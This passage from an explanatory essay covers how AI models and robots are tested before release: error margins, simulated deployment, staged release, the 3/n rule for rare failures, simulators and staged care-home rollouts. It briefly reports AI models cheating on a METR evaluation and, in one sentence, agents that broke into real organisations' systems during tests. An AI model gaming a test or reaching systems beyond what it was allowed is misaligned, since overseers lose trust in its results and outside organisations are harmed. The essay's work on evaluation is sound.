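Testers could also be more open about uncertainty. Only 16% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Even when testers report an error margin, it normally covers only some possible errors. METR's interval of 5 to 40 hours accounts for chance when cheating counts as failure, but the estimates under the other two rules, 71 hours and more than 270, fall outside it. Publishing the results under each reasonable rule, as METR did, is more honest than giving a single interval.

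*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a way to make tests more like real use. Developers take anonymised conversations with earlier models, let the new model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves. They can state the expected rate before release and compare it with the actual rate afterwards, so outsiders can judge the forecast. This is hardest when a model uses tools, because the testers may have to reconstruct the files and websites that the original conversation involved. The method also estimates how a model usually behaves, not the most it could do for a determined user.

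Developers can also release a model in stages and watch what happens. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first and planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. Early users try things that no tester thought of, and a developer can still withdraw the model or add safeguards while few people have it. But a few days is little time to find a rare fault, and the first customers may not resemble the later ones. Staged release works less well for models whose weights anyone can download because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, developers can't recall them. A model can also affect the outside world even before deployment. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations' systems during tests.

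## How much can tests show about a robot before it is deployed?

Testing a robot is slower than testing a language model, which can be asked hundreds of questions at once. A robot has to attempt its tasks one by one, and after most attempts somebody has to put the robot and the objects back where they started. Robots also overheat and break down. When the start-up Pantograph used six robots to compare GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1, 160 trials took a day and a half, according to Understanding Robots. This is a problem for buyers, who need to know how rarely a robot fails, because showing that failures are rare takes a great many trials.

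### What a clean record proves

Suppose a robot succeeds in all *n* of its trials. Its true failure rate, *p*, may still be well above zero, because even an unreliable robot can have a lucky run. If the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*. A tester who wants 95% confidence rules out every failure rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The highest rate that remains is the one for which:

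$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation is good when *n* is large.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Time at four minutes per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 40 minutes |
| 100 | 3% | 7 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 67 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 hours |

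Ten successes in ten trials can overstate a robot's reliability, since a robot that fails a quarter of the time would get that result in about one of every 18 sets of trials. Ten trials per task is nevertheless common. Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) used ten per task in *RoboLab*, a simulated benchmark of 120 tasks. They warn that if a robot succeeds about half the time at a task, ten trials give a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way. Their averages over all the tasks are much more precise.

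Showing that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 trials takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. At Pantograph's pace, that would occupy six robots for four weeks. Even a robot that fails on average once in 3,000 trials, a third of the allowed rate, has only a 37% chance of passing this test. After one failure, the tester needs about 4,700 trials in total, with no further failures, to support the same claim.

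The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. If the robot in the coffee test succeeded in all 100 trials, the table would give an upper bound of 3% on its failure rate. But those trials took place in only 20 homes, and by the same formula, as many as 14% of homes could have a kitchen where the robot always fails.

### From one item to a whole job

Small failure rates add up over a long job, as in the earlier 59-step example. If failures are independent, a robot that handles 96% of items correctly has a 13% chance of getting through 50 without a mistake. For a 90% chance, it would have to handle about 99.8% of items correctly, and demonstrating that rate would take roughly 1,400 test items without a failure.

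Rachman and colleagues give the example of a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time. If it makes 10,000 movements a day, it makes 100 mistakes a day, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital. To average one mistake a day, it would need to be right 99.99% of the time, and a tester would need to see about 30,000 movements without a mistake to establish that.

Real failures often come in clusters, which can make long jobs go better than this calculation suggests. Suppose glare from a window makes a robot fail at everything on 4% of its shifts, and it never fails otherwise. It succeeds with 96% of items on average and completes 96% of its 50-item jobs without a mistake. Its owner could probably prevent these failures by closing the blinds. Testers therefore need to record when failures happen as well as how many there are.

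### Hundreds of millions of miles

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report on whether developers could demonstrate the reliability of self-driving cars by test-driving them. Road accidents in the United States kill roughly one person for every 100 million miles driven. The 3/*n* rule implies that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take nearly 14 years to cover that distance.

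Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much more driving, because the test has to distinguish a real difference from chance. A rough calculation gives 5 billion miles for a car that is 20% safer and 100 billion for one that is 5% safer. Kalra and Paddock estimated that the cars would have to be driven hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, which would take existing fleets tens or even hundreds of years. They concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

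One way to shorten the test is to count crashes, which are more common than deaths. Bishop (2016) suggested this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply on a mailing list about system safety. By his reading of RAND's graph, about a million miles would be enough to show with 95% confidence that a driverless car's crash rate was at least as good as a human driver's. A hundred cars could cover that distance between them in a year by driving 10,000 miles each. He argued that crashes are a reasonable substitute for deaths because seat belts and air bags will still keep many crashes from killing anyone.

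A tester of household robots could similarly count spills instead of scalds. This would be less reliable than counting crashes, because nobody yet knows what proportion of a robot's spills would hurt someone. A person who stumbles with a hot drink usually tries to tip it away from other people, but a robot may not.

Rachman and colleagues note that self-driving taxis now operate in big cities. Their developers can therefore collect evidence from ordinary journeys as well as test drives, but passengers and everyone else on the road share the risk.

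### Testing in a simulator

A simulator can run many trials at once without breaking anything. Researchers call the difference between a robot's performance in simulation and on physical hardware the *sim-to-real gap*. It has many causes. Understanding Robots quotes the roboticist Chris Paxton as saying that developers have to get friction, mass and contact right, which gets harder as they simulate more things. People are difficult to simulate too. Fetch Robotics tested a warehouse robot in a simulation that assumed people would always go to the nearest robot. Real people didn't, and this small difference greatly affected how well the company's algorithms worked.

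Yang and colleagues tested whether *RoboLab* could stand in for physical trials. They used policies that had learned to control the robot from real recordings, so the policies could not have picked up the simulator's quirks in training. Four of the policies also had ratings from physical trials, and the simulator ranked those four in the same order. This is encouraging, but a random ranking of four policies would also match about 4% of the time (1 in 24). The scores matched less well, with a correlation of 0.68, though the two tests used different kinds of score.

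The simulator also helped show which changes affect performance. On two simple tasks, π0.5 succeeded at least 90% of the time under altered lighting, but only 60% of the time when the researchers moved the camera on the robot's wrist. A developer could use this to decide what to check on the physical robot. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark covers rigid objects on a table and leaves out cloth, cables and bags. It also has few tasks that need precise control of force, such as tightening a tap cartridge until it is snug.

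X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) instead compares tasks. The company adjusted its simulated arms until they followed commands to within millimetres of the real ones, then tested one policy on eight tasks in reality and in simulation. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.84 for scores that gave credit for partial progress and 0.74 for success rates. For the five tasks that required less precision, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.96.

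The recordings show differences in behavior that these figures don't measure. The policy's success rates for putting a spoon in a bowl were fairly close, at 100% in the real trials and 80% in the simulated ones, but the real robot picked up the spoon at the first try, while the simulated one typically needed many attempts. The policy also put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real trials and 0% of simulated ones. In the simulator, a failed attempt could fold the legs of the glasses, and the policy couldn't handle them once folded.

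Here the simulator was too pessimistic, so a developer who relied on it might have abandoned a useful robot. It would be more dangerous for a simulator to be too optimistic, which can happen if it pauses while the robot decides what to do. When X Square Robot tested GPT-6 Astra, the model took more than 30 seconds over each decision, and the simulated world paused until it had finished, whereas a real pan of milk would have kept heating and might have boiled over.

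### Choosing the most informative trials

Testers can also save time by choosing physical trials more carefully. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied a robot arm with three tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a block inside. They varied the position of the objects, the height of the table and the position of a camera. To evaluate their method of choosing trials, they first tested every feasible combination, which took 2,331 physical trials of about a minute each, or more than 700 per task.

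The method, called active testing, works like this:

1. The tester runs 30 trials with randomly chosen conditions.
2. A statistical model uses the results to predict the robot's score under every other combination, along with how uncertain each prediction is.
3. The tester runs the trial that should reduce the uncertainty most.
4. The model updates its predictions, and the tester repeats the last two steps until the budget runs out.

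With a limit of 100 trials, active testing typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials than random testing to predict the robot's scores equally accurately. The researchers compared the methods by having each choose trials from results they already had. This is a fair comparison, but it leaves out the extra work active testing can involve, such as moving the camera more often.

The predictions also show where a robot is weak, which a single success rate does not. The object's position affected performance most, followed by the camera and then the table. The robot did much worse at the lowest table height than at the highest, although its training included the same number of demonstrations at each.

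This reduction is useful to someone who wants to know how performance varies, but it does not mean that showing failures are rare takes 20 to 40% less effort. Liao and colleagues assumed that the robot would behave the same way each time under the same conditions, because it had seemed consistent in repeated trials. A robot that drops one cup in 1,000 for no visible reason would violate that assumption. The 3/*n* rule also needs trials that represent normal use, whereas active testing deliberately picks unusual ones. And the model covers only conditions that somebody decided to vary, so active testing won't reveal that the robot trips on carpet if nobody varies the flooring.

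### Predicting a trial as a video

Researchers can train a model to predict what a camera will see after a robot moves, instead of programming the physics. If the model learns mostly from successful demonstrations, it may predict success even when the robot makes a mistake. Before researchers corrected it, one model showed a cup hanging in the air after the gripper had let go.

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*. They trained a model on about 45,000 recordings of robots and 83,000 of people handling objects. They then altered the robots' recorded actions, for instance by making the gripper open too soon, and rewarded the model for generating videos that followed the altered actions and looked physically plausible.

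The test covered six policies, each with the same 90 real trials. For each trial, the model received the first camera image and the policy's sequence of actions, and generated a video of what would happen. GPT-5 then labeled the video a success or a failure. The predicted success rates correlated with the real ones at 0.98, with an average error of 2.4 percentage points.

These are excellent results, but the model was given the actions for the whole trial, apparently from the recording of the real robot, which made its task much easier. If a policy reached for a cup, missed and reached again, the second reach was already in the sequence. For the model to replace a physical trial, the policy would have to choose each action from the image the model had just predicted. Small errors in the images could then lead the policy to do something it would never have done in reality.

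Tu and colleagues also used their model to help a robot choose its actions. The model predicted the results of four possible actions, and a scoring program chose the best one. On 90 simulated tasks, this raised π0.5's success rate from 27.8% to 30.0%. This improvement does not show that the model could replace a physical test.

### Why a good ranking is not enough

The three evaluators have passed different tests.

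| Evaluator | Comparison with physical robots | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *RoboLab* | Four policies | Same ranking; correlation of 0.68 between scores |
| X2Real | One policy on eight tasks | Correlation of 0.74 for success and 0.84 for progress |
| Video model | Six policies in 90 trials each | Correlation of 0.98; average error of 2.4 points |

A high correlation is easier to achieve when the policies differ widely in success rate. An evaluator that is wrong by 2.4 percentage points can distinguish a policy that succeeds 20% of the time from one that succeeds 60% of the time, but not one that fails once in 100 trials from one that fails once in 1,000, because those success rates differ by only 0.9 points.

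More accurate predictions wouldn't solve this problem, because 90 trials contain too little information about rare failures. A policy that fails once in 100 trials has a 40% chance of getting through 90 without failing, and one that fails once in 1,000 has a 91% chance. Even an evaluator that reproduced all 90 trials perfectly could not reliably distinguish the two policies. It would need thousands of new trials, and somebody would have to check that its rare failures matched the real robot's.

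A new policy may also fail in ways that the six familiar ones did not. Suppose it learns to save time by sliding mugs across the table instead of lifting them. Whether a mug tips over may then depend on the friction between the mug and the table, which the earlier comparison hardly tested. The evaluator's accuracy on policies that lift mugs would be little evidence of its accuracy on this one.

Simulated evaluators are therefore more useful for finding failures than for proving that a robot has none. If a developer runs 100,000 simulated trials and finds 12 in which the robot pours coffee beside the mug, staff can recreate those 12 conditions with the physical robot and see whether it also misses the mug. If there are no failures in the simulated trials, the 3/*n* rule gives a very low failure rate, but that rate applies only in simulation.

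### What changes after release

Even a perfect record in physical trials describes only the robot and its surroundings at the time of the trials. Understanding Robots reports that Fauna Robotics had a robot that could walk on almost every surface until it encountered an extremely high-friction textured carpet. The team then bought a lot of carpets to test on, fixing a gap in the tests that they might never have noticed in their own building.

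Changes that seem minor to a person can sharply reduce a robot's success rate. In X Square Robot's simulator, the company's own model completed 58% of trials in which a robot had to move around and carry things. When the company changed the background and the table's appearance but kept the same objects, layouts and tasks, the figure fell to 5%, even though the robot had more time.

Robots also wear out. Some of Agility Robotics' older robots occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had gradually flexed out of position. A test of new robots would have had to simulate months of use to find this fault. π0.5 did badly when Yang and colleagues moved a wrist camera, so a knock to the camera could also cause failures.

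Strictly speaking, 3,000 trials without a failure are evidence only about the software version that ran during them. Repeating the trials for each new version would take one robot 200 hours, or five working weeks, so a company with one test robot and monthly updates could not finish testing one version before the next was due. It can repeat a smaller set of trials, but then it has to assume that the update didn't affect anything the smaller set doesn't test. An update can also introduce the same fault into every robot on the same day.

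Some dangers lie outside the task that a test measures. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot broke the human world record for 100 metres, but robots in that event ran into a barrier instead of stopping, and one caught fire. A sprint time does not measure whether a robot can stop safely, which matters more to a spectator standing beyond the finish line.

Bystanders are especially hard to include in a test. Laboratory staff know to keep clear of a moving arm, but a visitor to a care home, who didn't choose to use the robot and doesn't know how it moves, may lean across the arm to kiss her grandmother. A success rate for serving coffee doesn't measure the risk to her unless the trials include people who behave as she does, and testers can't ethically risk burning people in thousands of trials. They can use dummies instead, but they have to program any sudden movements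 the dummies make.

Rare faults matter more as the number of robots grows. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection that companies will ship around 82,000 humanoids in 2026, compared with about 2,500 in 2024. If each of the 2026 robots made 10,000 movements a day, a fault that occurred once in a billion movements would appear somewhere on more than half of days. Ruling out such a fault before deployment would take 3 billion test movements without a fault.

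### Releasing robots in stages

A developer can instead release a few robots, watch them closely, and release more only if their record is good. Suppose a company wants care-home robots to serve hot coffee, and each robot serves 50 cups a day. The table below shows one possible plan, and its last column assumes that nobody gets scalded.

| Stage | Cups served | Highest scalding rate not ruled out |
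|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, with dummies as residents | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 20 robots for 90 days, each with a supervisor | 90,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 500 robots for 90 days, with remote monitoring | 2.25 million | 1 in 750,000 |

The third stage provides evidence that no laboratory could realistically collect. At four minutes a cup, one robot working nonstop would need about 17 years to complete 2.25 million trials.

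The plan works only if the company finds out about failures. Residents may not report a small spill, and staff who like the robot may wipe it up and say nothing. The company needs records from the robots as well as reports from people, and it should count near misses and emergency stops, since these will be more common than injuries. It also needs to count the times a supervisor steps in. Otherwise, a second stage with no failures shows only that the robot is safe with a supervisor, and the third stage has no supervisor.

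Before each stage begins, the company should decide what would make it stop, because it will be tempted to explain away an accident once customers are waiting. It also needs a way to halt every robot quickly and restore the previous software. Updates can go through the same stages, starting with a few supervised robots. The first care homes should include some with narrow corridors, thick carpets and confused residents, because second-stage results from only modern, quiet homes would be of little use in predicting how the robots will perform in the third stage.

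A company that deploys robots in stages accepts that nobody can fully measure their safety in advance. Part of the test takes place after release, and the residents take part in it. Kalra and Paddock reached a similar conclusion about cars, and called for new testing methods and adaptable regulations. Tests before release still matter, because they determine how much risk the first residents take. But 3,000 cups without a failure in the laboratory do not rule out a scalding rate of 1 in 1,000, which would mean about 90 scalds if the second stage ran to the end. The 20 robots would then scald somebody about once a day, so the company would probably find out within days and could stop.

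The first resident would still have been burned. The company can make early failures less harmful without knowing how often they will happen. It could limit the robot's speed and grip force, put lids on the cups, and serve the first 90,000 coffees lukewarm. The care homes would then find out how often the robot spills drinks before letting it carry hot ones.
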